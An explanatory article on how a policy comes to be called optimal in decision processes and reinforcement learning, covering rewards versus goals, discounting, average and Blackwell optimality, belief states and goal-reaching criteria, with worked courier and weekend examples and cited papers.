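# How an Agent's Policy Comes to Be Called Optimal: Goals, Reward and Minimal Resource Use

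## What must be specified before a policy can be called good or optimal?

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The agent can be a driver, a thermostat, a company or a computer program, and the rule can be as short as "always turn left". Operations research, control engineering and economics study policies, as does reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn them by trial and error. A policy is optimal only by some standard of comparison, in some environment and among some set of alternative policies. The word has no definite meaning until these are specified, though writers in these fields often use it as if optimality were a property of the policy alone.

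### A description without a ranking

The raw material is a controlled process: a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, arrive at this object by taking the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, and removing its rewards. ("Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state.)

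A courier is at a depot with a van and a parcel. He can stay put, take a long road that always gets him to the customer in 10 steps, or take a short track that reaches a ford after one step. With probability 0.95 he crosses the ford and reaches the customer on the second step; otherwise the van gets stuck in the river for good. He burns fuel only when driving.

Each run leaves behind a history, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. As Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, point out, a policy and a distribution over starting states together fix the probability of everything that can follow. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes this probability as a product. Without the reward terms it reads:

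P(history) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here p₀ is the probability of the starting state, each π is the probability of the action under the policy, and each p is the probability that the environment produces the next state. For the courier who takes the track, every factor is 1 except the last. The history "depot, ford, customer" therefore has probability 0.95, and "depot, ford, river" has probability 0.05. Taking the long road and staying put each produce a single history with probability 1.

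These numbers completely describe what will happen, but they don't include a ranking of the policies. Someone who wanted the parcel lost could look at the same numbers and prefer the track to the road. Ranking the policies requires a separate standard, and which policy comes first depends on the standard chosen. The table gives the probability that each policy meets each of three standards.

| Standard | Stay put | Long road | Short track |
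|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive eventually | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Arrive within five steps | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Use no fuel | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual textbook picture makes this step easy to miss. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the environment produces the rewards as well as the next situation, so rewards look like just another part of the environment. In Murphy's account, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) goes further and states goals without reference to the environment. Goals concern which histories are desirable, while the environment limits which are possible. The courier's district has a river in it, for example, but how bad it is to end up in the river depends on what somebody wants.

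### Goals, rewards and preferences

A goal is what the agent should bring about, in the simplest case a set of states to reach. A reward is a number attached to each step of a run. A cost is a negative reward, so minimising costs is the same as maximising rewards. The return combines the rewards of a single run into one number, usually by adding them up. The value of a policy from a given state is its expected return, which is the average return of the runs it may produce from that state, each weighted by its probability.

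If the courier receives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step, each run returns 1 or 0. The values of the long road, the short track and staying put are then 1, 0.95 and 0, as in the first row of the table. If his only reward is instead −1 for every step of driving, the values become −10, −2 and 0. This reward favors using as little fuel as possible. Staying put ranks first, as it did when the standard was to use no fuel, but the track now ranks above the road instead of tying with it.

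A preference relation can specify the goal without numbers. It states which of two outcomes, or two lotteries over outcomes, is at least as good as the other. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) combines an environment with only a preference relation over probability distributions of complete histories. It defines a policy as optimal if, from every point a run could reach, its result is at least as desirable as that of any other policy. Such a policy may not exist. If a customer prefers the road to the track, the track to no delivery attempt, and no attempt to the road, each of the three policies is worse than another, so none is optimal.

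### What a claim of optimality presupposes

To determine which policy is best, a process with rewards also needs a criterion for comparing whole sequences of rewards. Puterman and Chan use the term Markov decision *problem* only when such a criterion has been added. A complete claim of optimality therefore has to state the standard of comparison, how outcomes combine over time and over chance, which policies are being compared, what the environment is like, and where the agent starts.

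An example from *12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, shows the importance of how rewards are combined over time. Every weekend Sam either parties or relaxes. When he is healthy, partying is worth 10 and relaxing 7; when he is sick, partying is worth 2 and relaxing 0. If he is healthy, he gets sick with probability 0.3 after partying and 0.05 after relaxing. If he is sick, he recovers with probability 0.1 after partying and 0.5 after relaxing. The weekends never end, so the plain sum of rewards is infinite under all four possible policies and cannot be used to rank them. If each weekend's delay multiplies a reward by 0.8 (discounting, which the next section covers), Sam does best to party when healthy and relax when sick.

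Poole and Mackworth leave the long-run average as an exercise. It gives a different best policy, although Sam's world and rewards are unchanged. Partying when healthy and relaxing when sick keeps Sam healthy on 62.5% of weekends and earns him 6.25 per weekend. Always relaxing keeps him healthy on about 91% of weekends and earns about 6.36, more than any other policy. The long-run average is also unaffected by rewards in any finite stretch of time, so a million followed by an endless run of ones scores no better than a zero followed by the same run.

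When outcomes depend on chance, we must also specify how to compare uncertain payments. Suppose the customer pays 100 for a parcel that comes by road and 110 for one that comes by the track. The track earns 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 on average, so a courier who goes by the average takes it. Puterman and Chan call such a decision maker risk neutral, and give the square root of the payment as an example of a scale for someone who dislikes risk. On that scale the road scores 10 and the track averages 0.95 × √110, or about 9.96, so the cautious courier takes the road. They add that a football coach may reasonably take risks when behind and avoid them when ahead, even within one match.

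Whether a policy is optimal also depends on which other policies are available. If the road is closed to vans, the track becomes the optimal way to "arrive eventually", with the same 0.95 that made it second best before. Restricting what a policy may take into account also rules out some policies. A fixed rule that sees only the current state cannot follow an instruction to wait at the depot for exactly two steps and then leave, because the depot looks the same at every step; the courier needs a memory or a clock. Puterman and Chan define optimality over the widest class, policies that may consult the whole history and may randomise, even though much simpler policies often do equally well under the common criteria. But Poole and Mackworth note that when a process stops at a known time, a policy that takes the time into account can beat every policy that ignores it.

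Whether a policy is optimal depends on the environment's probabilities, which, as Murphy remarks, the agent usually does not know. A 10% chance that a landslide blocks the long road would cut the probability of arriving by that road to 0.9 and make the track the best choice. A courier who wrongly believes this risk exists will choose the track, and his choice can correctly be called optimal given his beliefs but suboptimal given the actual probabilities.

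Whether a policy is optimal can depend on which starting states are considered, and authors treat these differently. Abel and colleagues measure a policy from one fixed start, while Murphy averages over possible starts. Poole and Mackworth require an optimal policy to do at least as well as any other from every state. For example, a courier's policy might be to take the long road from the depot, but to stay put if he is ever at the ford. This policy is optimal when measured from the depot, since he never reaches the ford, but it fails Poole and Mackworth's requirement because crossing from the ford would deliver the parcel 19 times in 20.

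### The numbers and what they stand for

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain this with the linguistic distinction between an expression's form and its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. For goals, the elementary expressions are rewards, and a rule for combining them over time and across chance outcomes turns them into values, which rank the policies. On Abel and Ho's account, the meaning of a goal is this ranking, and the numbers are part of its form.

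If the courier's reward for arriving is 10 instead of 1, the values of road, track and staying put change from 1, 0.95 and 0 to 10, 9.5 and 0. The ordering stays the same, so the two reward schemes express the same goal in different forms. The form of a goal still has practical consequences. In Abel and Ho's example, eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but the second makes planning easier because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

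Other changes of form alter the meaning unintentionally. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, the best policy under this scheme is to repeatedly slow down and improve again. The extra reward, which was meant to help her reach her original goal, has replaced it.

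How much detail to include in the meaning of a goal is a choice. One could identify a goal with its set of optimal policies and ignore how the other policies rank, an option that *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) mentions while working mainly with full orderings. Abel and colleagues argue for more detail with a small grid world that has a goal square and a fire. The instruction "reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best route, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never moves. Similarly, the courier's five-step deadline scores both the long road and staying put at zero, though most customers would prefer a late parcel to none.

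Bowling and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about defining goals by behaviour. If a goal is a ranking of policies, then whoever states the goal has already worked out what to do, and the agent needs little intelligence beyond what it takes to carry out the top policy. They start instead from preferences over histories, and derive the ranking of policies once an environment is given. The courier example supports them. The ranking "road before track before staying put" is useless in a town with other roads, whereas the goal "arrive eventually" still applies there and yields a new ranking. Abel and Ho's account survives the objection if one reads the ordering as the meaning of a reward function *in a given environment*, which is how Abel and colleagues set up their formal results.

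### Good policies, optimal policies and bad goals

"Good" and "optimal" make different demands. A good policy lies above some threshold; an optimal one is unbeaten. If the courier's employer accepts any plan that delivers with a probability of at least 0.9, the road and the track are both good and only the road is optimal. If she insists on 0.99 and the road is closed, the track is optimal and still not good enough. Neither property implies the other, and a claim that a policy is good needs a threshold in addition to everything that a claim of optimality needs. Abel and colleagues build the weaker notion into their account through sets of acceptable policies. In the looser of their two versions, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each comes within a fixed margin of the best and all of them beat every unacceptable one. (Whether an agent should be content with "good enough",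 known as satisficing, is a separate matter for a later section.)

"Unbeaten" has two readings. *9.5 Decision Processes*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, defines a policy as optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The later edition requires the policy to be at least as good as every other policy in every state. These definitions agree when values are numbers, because any two numbers can be compared. They can differ when a preference relation leaves some options unranked against each other. A customer might prefer either a slow, certain delivery or a fast, risky one to none, but be unable to say which of the two she prefers. Neither delivery policy is then beaten, but neither is at least as good as the other, so both are optimal only under the earlier definition.

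A policy can be optimal for a goal that is itself a poor one. The courier who never leaves the depot has an optimal policy for using no fuel, and anyone who complains about the undelivered parcel is objecting to his goal. Abel and colleagues separate the choice of goal from its pursuit with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she sets up. Bob can do this flawlessly even when Alice's reward misstates her task. They cite several lines of work on how easily that happens, including a remark by Littman and colleagues on the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". Alice can also express her task exactly but have chosen a foolish one. To criticise that choice, she or anyone else has to appeal to a further standard, such as parcels delivered or customers kept, and must specify the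 same details for that standard before using it to rank anything.

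## How does maximising reward define an optimal policy?

Adding a reward to each step turns a controlled process into a Markov decision process, the model in which mathematicians have worked out most of the theory of optimal policies. The most common criterion is the discounted sum of rewards. If a run earns the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward shrinks by the factor γ for each step of delay, which keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends. A policy is optimal under this criterion if its expected return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy.

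### From values to actions

As Murphy points out, the return equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. Taking averages gives an equation for the value v of a policy π in each state s:

v(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) v(s′)

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A process with 20 states gives 20 such equations in 20 unknowns, which can be solved with ordinary algebra.

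The best achievable values, v*, satisfy a similar equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v*(s′) ]

The highest expected return from a state comes from choosing the best action now and acting optimally afterwards. If v* is known, an optimal policy can therefore be found by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. This requires considering only one step ahead, because v*(s′) already accounts for everything after that step.

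Sam's weekends, from the previous section, are small enough to solve by hand. Take γ = 0.8 and suppose that he parties when healthy (H), which earns 10 and keeps him healthy with probability 0.7, and relaxes when sick (S), which earns nothing and cures him with probability 0.5. Then

v(H) = 10 + 0.8 × [0.7 v(H) + 0.3 v(S)]

v(S) = 0 + 0.8 × [0.5 v(H) + 0.5 v(S)]

The equation for v(S) simplifies to v(S) = ⅔ v(H), and substituting this into the other equation gives v(H) ≈ 35.7 and v(S) ≈ 23.8. We can test the policy by changing one weekend's action and using these values for the state that follows. A healthy Sam who relaxes this weekend expects 7 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 35.7 + 0.05 × 23.8) ≈ 35.1, which is less than 35.7. A sick Sam who parties expects 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 35.7 + 0.9 × 23.8) ≈ 22.0, which is less than 23.8. The values therefore satisfy Bellman's equation, and the policy is optimal.

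Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that a policy is optimal for a given discount factor exactly when no policy that differs from it in a single state does better. With 20 states and four actions in each, about a trillion policies assign one action to each state, but testing whether one of them is optimal takes only 60 comparisons.

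### Why a simple rule is enough

Sam's best policy always takes the same action in the same state. It doesn't depend on the date or his past, and it involves no randomness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) restates the classical result that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy of this kind, which one can find using Bellman's equation. The result holds for processes with discounting and finitely many states and actions.

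Under any policy, even one that uses the whole history or randomises, the reward for one step plus γ times the v* of the next state averages at most v*(s), because v*(s) is a maximum over actions. Repeating this argument gives the same bound for the discounted rewards of n steps plus γⁿ times the v* of the state then reached. The extra term vanishes as n grows, so no policy can earn more than v*(s) on average. If a policy always picks a maximising action, these averages equal v*(s), so it earns v*(s) on average.

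The argument doesn't depend on where the run starts, so one policy can be best from every starting state. Sam's best plan when healthy doesn't conflict with his best plan when sick. What he does when sick affects his prospects when healthy only through the value of being sick, and since probabilities are never negative, raising that value can't lower those prospects. In general, taking the best action in one state never lowers the value of another.

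If a single decision has to cover several states, the best choice can differ between them. Suppose Sam must either always party or always relax, and γ is 0.7. From the healthy state, always partying is worth 23.7 and always relaxing 22.1. From the sick state, the values are 9.9 and 11.9. Neither rule is best from both states, so which one is optimal depends on where Sam starts.

### The discount factor as part of the standard

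Suppose the courier earns a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise, with the delay counted from the moment he sets out. The long road takes 10 steps and is worth γ¹⁰. The short track takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.95, so it is worth 0.95γ². The road wins only if γ⁸ exceeds 0.95, that is, if γ exceeds about 0.9936. (Murphy's way of counting leaves the first reward undiscounted. This divides both values by γ and leaves the ranking as it was.)

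With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the road is worth 0.904 and the track 0.931, so the optimal policy takes the track and loses one parcel in 20. With γ at 0.999, the road is worth 0.990 and the track 0.948, so the optimal policy takes the road. An employer who wants the parcel to "arrive eventually" therefore changes the goal by setting γ to 0.99, even though the rewards stay the same.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. Murphy reads 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading, γ describes the environment and can be right or wrong. If the customer cancels with a probability of more than 0.64% per step, the track does give the parcel a better chance of reaching someone who still wants it. The discount factor can also express a preference for getting things sooner, and a later section discusses the axioms that would justify this.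 Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, observe that in some applications it is only an artificial parameter that helps the learning algorithm converge. The choice of policy may then depend on treating a delivery ten steps away as worth 10% less than an immediate one, even though nobody has decided that it is.

The value of γ also has no meaning without the length of a step. In Murphy's example, steps of a tenth of a second and a γ of 0.95 give a horizon of about two seconds. Halving the length of each step in the courier's trip would raise the threshold between track and road from 0.9936 to about 0.9968.

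### Criteria without discounting

When a run has a known length, one can add up the rewards. The best policy then usually depends on the time left, and one finds it by working backwards from the end. On his last weekend, Sam parties whatever his health, and expects a reward of 10 if healthy and 2 if sick. If he is sick with two weekends left, he expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 from relaxing and 2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 from partying, so he relaxes. Continuing backwards shows that Sam should party only on the last three weekends when healthy, and only on the last one when sick.

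For endless runs, the main alternative to discounting is the long-run average, which is the limit of the total reward over the first T steps divided by T as T grows. It requires no discount factor, but no finite stretch of rewards affects it. The reward streams 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … therefore both average 1, although the second gives more reward at the first step and the same reward afterwards. The courier delivers at most one parcel, so his reward over an endless run averages zero whether he takes the road, takes the track or never leaves the depot, and all three policies are optimal by this measure.

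A small change in the policy can also change its average reward drastically. Imagine a worker who earns 1 per step in one room and nothing in a second room, which he can never leave once he enters. His average is 1 if he never goes through the door between them, but 0 if he goes through it with a probability of one in a million per step. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such discontinuities can make it inefficient to search for a good policy by small adjustments.

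Blackwell optimality, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962, accounts for long-run reward without ignoring early rewards. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The stream 1, 1, 1, … has the discounted value 1/(1 − γ), and 0, 1, 1, … has the value γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 for every γ, so the first stream is better. For the courier, the values of road and track approach 1 and 0.95 as γ approaches 1, so the road is Blackwell optimal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that Blackwell optimality selects the shortest policy among those most likely to succeed. If two roads were equally safe, the courier would therefore take the shorter one.

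The table compares the criteria on the two running examples.

| Criterion | Sam | Courier with reward 1 on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a known number of steps | When healthy, relax until the last three weekends; when sick, until the last one | Road if there are at least 10 steps, track if there are two to nine |
| Discounted sum | γ = 0.8: party when healthy, relax when sick | γ = 0.99: track |
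| Long-run average | Always relax | All policies tie |
| Blackwell | Always relax | Road |

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best long-run average, but a policy with the best average may not be Blackwell-optimal, as the two reward streams show. Other criteria lie between these two. When γ is close to 1, the value of a policy is roughly its average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a constant called the bias, plus terms that shrink as γ approaches 1. The average criterion compares only the averages. Bias optimality also compares the biases when the averages tie, which is enough to separate the two streams. Each further criterion compares one more term, and Blackwell optimality compares them all. Allamigeon and colleagues report that in a process with n states, it is always enough to compare terms up to index n − 2, where the average has index −1 and the bias index 0. For processes without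 chance, they show that the number of terms needed grows only about as fast as the square root of n.

A Blackwell-optimal policy exists in every finite process. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof, and Sam's case illustrates it. Solving his equations for a general γ shows that, from the healthy state, partying when healthy and relaxing when sick is worth

10(1 − 0.5γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.2γ)]

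while always relaxing is worth

7(1 − 0.5γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − 0.45γ)]

Every policy that assigns a fixed action to each state has a value of this form, one polynomial in γ divided by another. Two such expressions are either identical or equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many such policies, their values stop crossing above some γ less than 1, and their ranking stays the same from there. Whichever policy is best in that range is Blackwell optimal. Sam's two values cross at γ = 30/31, or about 0.968. If γ is the chance that there will be another weekend, this corresponds to an expected 31 weekends. Sam should party when healthy if he expects fewer than that, and relax if he expects more.

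### How close to 1 is close enough?

If we knew in advance where the last crossing lies, we could compute a Blackwell-optimal policy with the ordinary methods for discounted problems. This would help because Grand-Clément and Petrik know of only two algorithms that compute such policies directly, both complicated, and know of no available implementation of either.

Checking a few values of γ is no substitute for such knowledge. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent has three options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Option B gives nothing immediately, 6 at the next step and −8 at the one after, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². Option C gives 8/3 and −16/9 at those two later steps. A is best for γ below 1/4, B between 1/4 and 1/2, and A again from 1/2 onwards, except that C ties with A at exactly 3/4, where both have value 1. Someone who solved the problem at γ = 3/4 could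 therefore choose C, which is not Blackwell optimal, instead of A, which is. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the threshold above which *every* discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal the Blackwell discount factor, and in this example it is 3/4. They also show that, even with only two policies, the best one can switch any number of times as γ rises, at freely chosen values of γ.

Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a bound on this threshold that holds for any finite process with rational rewards and probabilities. They use the fact that a crossing point is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and apply a theorem on how close two roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be. The bound is extremely cautious. For Sam, whose true threshold is 1/31 below 1, their formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only when γ is within about 10⁻³⁰ of 1, which is closer than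 standard double-precision numbers can get without equalling 1.

Allamigeon and colleagues sharpen the bound considerably by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. They state the result for the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ. For n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, it is enough for ρ to be smaller than

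1 / [4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C]

where C is the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle. Sam's case has n = 2, W = 10, M = 20 and C = 3, so the formula gives 1/2400. Any discount factor above about 0.9996 is therefore safe for him.

The required γ still approaches 1 rapidly as the number of states grows, and a better proof cannot avoid this, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct a process in which it happens. The process is like a ladder. At the bottom, the agent can stay put for zero reward or accept a penalty for a 1/M chance of reaching the first rung. From each rung it climbs to the next with probability 1/M and otherwise falls back to the bottom. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent should climb, since the endless reward at the top eventually outweighs any number of penalties. But with ten states, M = 10 and a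 penalty of 1, the agent needs nine successes in a row, and climbing is optimal only if γ is within about a billionth of 1. The ladder and the general bound share the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ but differ by another factor that still grows exponentially with the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues call closing this gap an important open problem.

Getting the best average alone can be much easier. For processes without chance, their bounds confirm an older result that 1/(1 − γ) need only be of the order of Wn³, which grows far more slowly than the number for the ladder. The requirement can be weaker still for approximate answers. In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2024) study how many samples of an unknown process are needed to find a policy whose average is within ε of the best. They turn the problem into a discounted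 one, and when every state that matters in the long run can be reached from every other, the number of samples grows with H/ε². H is the largest advantage in total reward that one starting state has over another under the optimal policy. For Sam it is about 12.7, the long-run advantage of starting healthy over starting sick. An earlier paper, *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023), obtains improved bounds for discounted problems when γ is at least 1 − 1/H, so the relevant scale there is H and not an exponential in the number of states.

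Learning an exactly Blackwell-optimal policy from samples is harder, and sometimes impossible. An arbitrarily small difference in average reward outweighs any finite early gain, so a tiny estimation error can reverse the ranking of two policies. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) reports an earlier result by Boone and Gaujal for deterministic processes. They showed that a method can reliably identify a Blackwell-optimal policy only if there is a single bias-optimal policy and every policy with the best average reward ends up in the same cycle of states wherever it starts. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends the criterion to decision makers who care about risk as well as expected reward.

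### When waiting always pays

The existence results above all assume finitely many states and actions. Without this assumption there may be no optimal policy. Suppose that an agent can stop whenever it likes, and that stopping at step n earns an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/n. Stopping one step later always earns more, but never stopping earns nothing. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because every possible reward is less than 1. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such cases by defining the value of a problem as the least number that no policy can exceed (the supremum). Here the value is 1, and no policy attains it.

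The agent's state has to include the step count because the reward depends on it, so the process has infinitely many states. Discounting by a factor γ restores an optimal policy in this example. Waiting at step n is worthwhile only while γ exceeds 1 − 1/n², so the agent should stop at step 4 if γ is 0.9 and at step 32 if γ is 0.999. But the best stopping time keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all γ close to 1, which means there is no Blackwell-optimal policy.

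A constraint can also leave a finite process with no optimal policy, even with discounting. Miller and colleagues study systems that switch between a trusted and an experimental controller, and point out that there may be no optimal policy among those that guarantee reaching a target state. Suppose the courier earns 1 for every step he spends at the depot but must be certain to deliver the parcel eventually. Leaving after 101 steps earns more than leaving after 100, and each further step of waiting adds more, but staying forever is forbidden. The proof that a simple rule is enough doesn't apply here because the constraint covers the whole run, while Bellman's equation compares actions one state at a time.

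### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in, but often it has only partial observations. Suppose the courier can cross the ford when the river is low, as it is on 95% of days, and gets stuck when it is high. He can't see the river from the depot, but he can read a gauge. It shows "high" on 80% of the days when the river is high and on 10% of the days when it is low.

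He uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to take the reading into account. A "high" reading lowers the probability of a low river from 0.95 to 0.095/0.135, or about 0.70, and a "low" reading raises it to 0.855/0.865, or about 0.99. With γ = 0.99, he should take the track only if this probability exceeds γ⁸, or about 0.923, so he takes the road after "high" and the track after "low".

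An agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. Murphy describes the belief state as a sufficient statistic for the optimal policy, meaning that the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest of its history. If the courier takes two independent readings, "high" then "low" leaves him with the same belief as "low" then "high", so the same action is best. Treating beliefs as states gives an ordinary Markov decision process, to which Bellman's equation applies. The solution also accounts for the value of information. If the gauge takes one step to read, reading it first and then choosing a route is worth about 0.950, compared with 0.931 for setting off along the track at once.

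In practice, the number of possible beliefs makes an optimal policy hard to compute. Even two hidden states allow a continuous range of beliefs, and Murphy calls computing the belief state and the resulting optimal policy "wildly intractable" in general. The definition of an optimal policy is still clear, as it is for a known process that is too large to solve.

The same idea covers an agent that does not know the environment's probabilities, since it can treat them as part of the hidden state. In Murphy's simplest example, a slot machine pays out with an unknown probability. The player's belief depends only on the initial assumptions and the number of wins and losses so far. The best policy balances the reward of the next pull against what the player would learn from it.

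Which policy is optimal depends partly on the agent's initial assumptions, known as the prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, examines agents that maximise expected reward over a very broad class of possible environments, and proves that an unlucky prior can make such an agent misbehave drastically even while it follows the best policy under that prior. Leike also shows that one definition of optimality that avoids the prior fails to rule out any policy. It calls a policy optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, and every policy meets this condition when all computable environments are allowed.

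## What does it mean to reach a goal optimally?

Instead of rewards, many tasks have a set of goal states, for example all the states in which the customer has the courier's parcel. But a run may enter this set early or late, leave it again, or never enter it, and the goal of reaching the set doesn't determine how to compare these outcomes.

### Five ways to measure arrival

Let T be the first step at which the agent is in the goal set, with T = ∞ if it never gets there. The table shows how five criteria apply to the courier. The long road takes him ten steps, and the short track takes two but has a 5% risk of getting stuck. We assume that he stays with the customer once he arrives.

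| Criterion | Formula | Long road | Short track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever arriving | P(T < ∞) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Arriving by step 5 | P(T ≤ 5) | 0 | 0.95 |
| Being there at step 10 | P(s₁₀ in the goal set) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Discounted time of first arrival, γ = 0.99 | E[γᵀ] | 0.904 | 0.931 |
| Share of the first 100 steps spent there | expected steps at the goal / 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

If a policy is scored by its chance of ever arriving, speed doesn't matter, so a courier who waits a year before taking the road still scores 1. If it is scored by its chance of arriving by a deadline, arrival at step 1 counts the same as arrival at step 5. If the score is the share of time spent with the customer, the better route depends on the length of the run. In H steps, the road gives H − 9 steps with the customer and the track gives an average of 0.95 × (H − 1), so the road is better only if H exceeds 161.

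Being at the goal at an exact time differs from meeting a deadline when the agent can't stay there. The courier can meet a ten-step deadline by taking the track at once, even if parking rules force him to leave one step after arriving. But under those rules, to be at the goal at exactly step 10 by that route, he has to wait at the depot for eight steps first.

Leaving the goal also reduces the time spent there. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the expected number of steps at the goal in a run of length H is at least

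(1 − p) × (H − E[min(T, H)])

where p is the highest probability, at any step, that an agent which has already arrived is outside the goal. If the courier takes the road in a run of 100 steps and p is 0.1, the bound guarantees 0.9 × 90 = 81 steps with the customer. In the paper's experiments, training for faster arrival also made the agent less likely to leave.

When positions vary continuously, an agent usually has no chance of hitting one exact point. *PathBridger* (2026) therefore counts any state as reaching the goal if its relevant features lie within a small distance of the target. The run ends the first time the agent enters such a state, so it receives the reward at most once. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) keeps the exact point as the goal, but its value function measures the probability density of the agent's future visits there,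 with later visits discounted.

### Three formulations and a river

In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) prove that the choice among these criteria can change the optimal policy, although researchers who train programs to reach goals often treat it as a minor modelling decision. They describe three common formulations, each with its own rewards and discount factors, which may depend on the step and the state. A reward's weight is the product of the discount factors of all earlier steps, so the first step's reward is undiscounted, as in Murphy's convention.

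| Formulation | Reward at step t | Discount factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | 1 − γ at the goal, otherwise 0 | γ | Discounted share of time at the goal |
| Exact timing | 1 at the goal if t = K, otherwise 0 | 1 | Probability of being at the goal at step K |
| Opportunity window | 1 at the goal if t ≤ K, otherwise 0 | γ away from the goal, 0 at the goal | Expected γᵀ⁻¹, counting only arrivals by step K |

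With a persistent goal, the agent earns a reward at every step it spends there, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With an opportunity window, the discount factor is 0 at the goal, so later rewards add nothing to the total, as if the run had ended on arrival.

Modirshanechi and colleagues illustrate their proof with an agent that has to cross a river. It can jump from where it stands, with, say, an 8% chance of success, or walk one step along the bank and jump from there with a better chance. If either jump fails, the agent is trapped. It can also keep walking and cross by a bridge, which takes three steps in all and always works.

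To see the disagreement in numbers, suppose that the second jump succeeds 10% of the time, that γ is 0.5 and K is 2, and that the agent stays at the goal after crossing. The three plans then have these values:

| Formulation | Jump at once | Walk one step, then jump | Take the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Exact timing | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Opportunity window | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |

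If the goal is persistent, the agent should take the bridge, because arriving with certainty after three steps is worth γ² = 0.25. The bridge is useless under the other two formulations, exact timing and the opportunity window, because it takes more than two steps. Under exact timing, the agent should choose the jump with the better chance. Under the opportunity window, it should jump at once, because the delay halves the value of the better jump.

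Write ε₁ for the chance of success of the immediate jump and ε₂ for that of the later one. The bridge beats the immediate jump under a persistent goal if γ² > ε₁, and it beats the later jump if γ > ε₂. Exact timing favours the later jump if ε₂ > ε₁, and the opportunity window favours the immediate one if ε₁ > γε₂. All three formulations therefore disagree whenever

max(√ε₁, ε₂) < γ < ε₁/ε₂ < 1

With chances of 8% and 10%, this holds for any γ between about 0.28 and 0.8.

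The result shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are or how much value a wrong choice loses. Discount factors in practice are often much closer to 1. With a γ of 0.99, this example produces a three-way disagreement only if the two jumps are almost equally likely to succeed, say 8% and 8.05%, so confusing exact timing with an opportunity window would lose almost no value. Confusing either with a persistent goal would still lose a lot, since the agent would take an 8% gamble worth 0.08 instead of a bridge worth 0.98.

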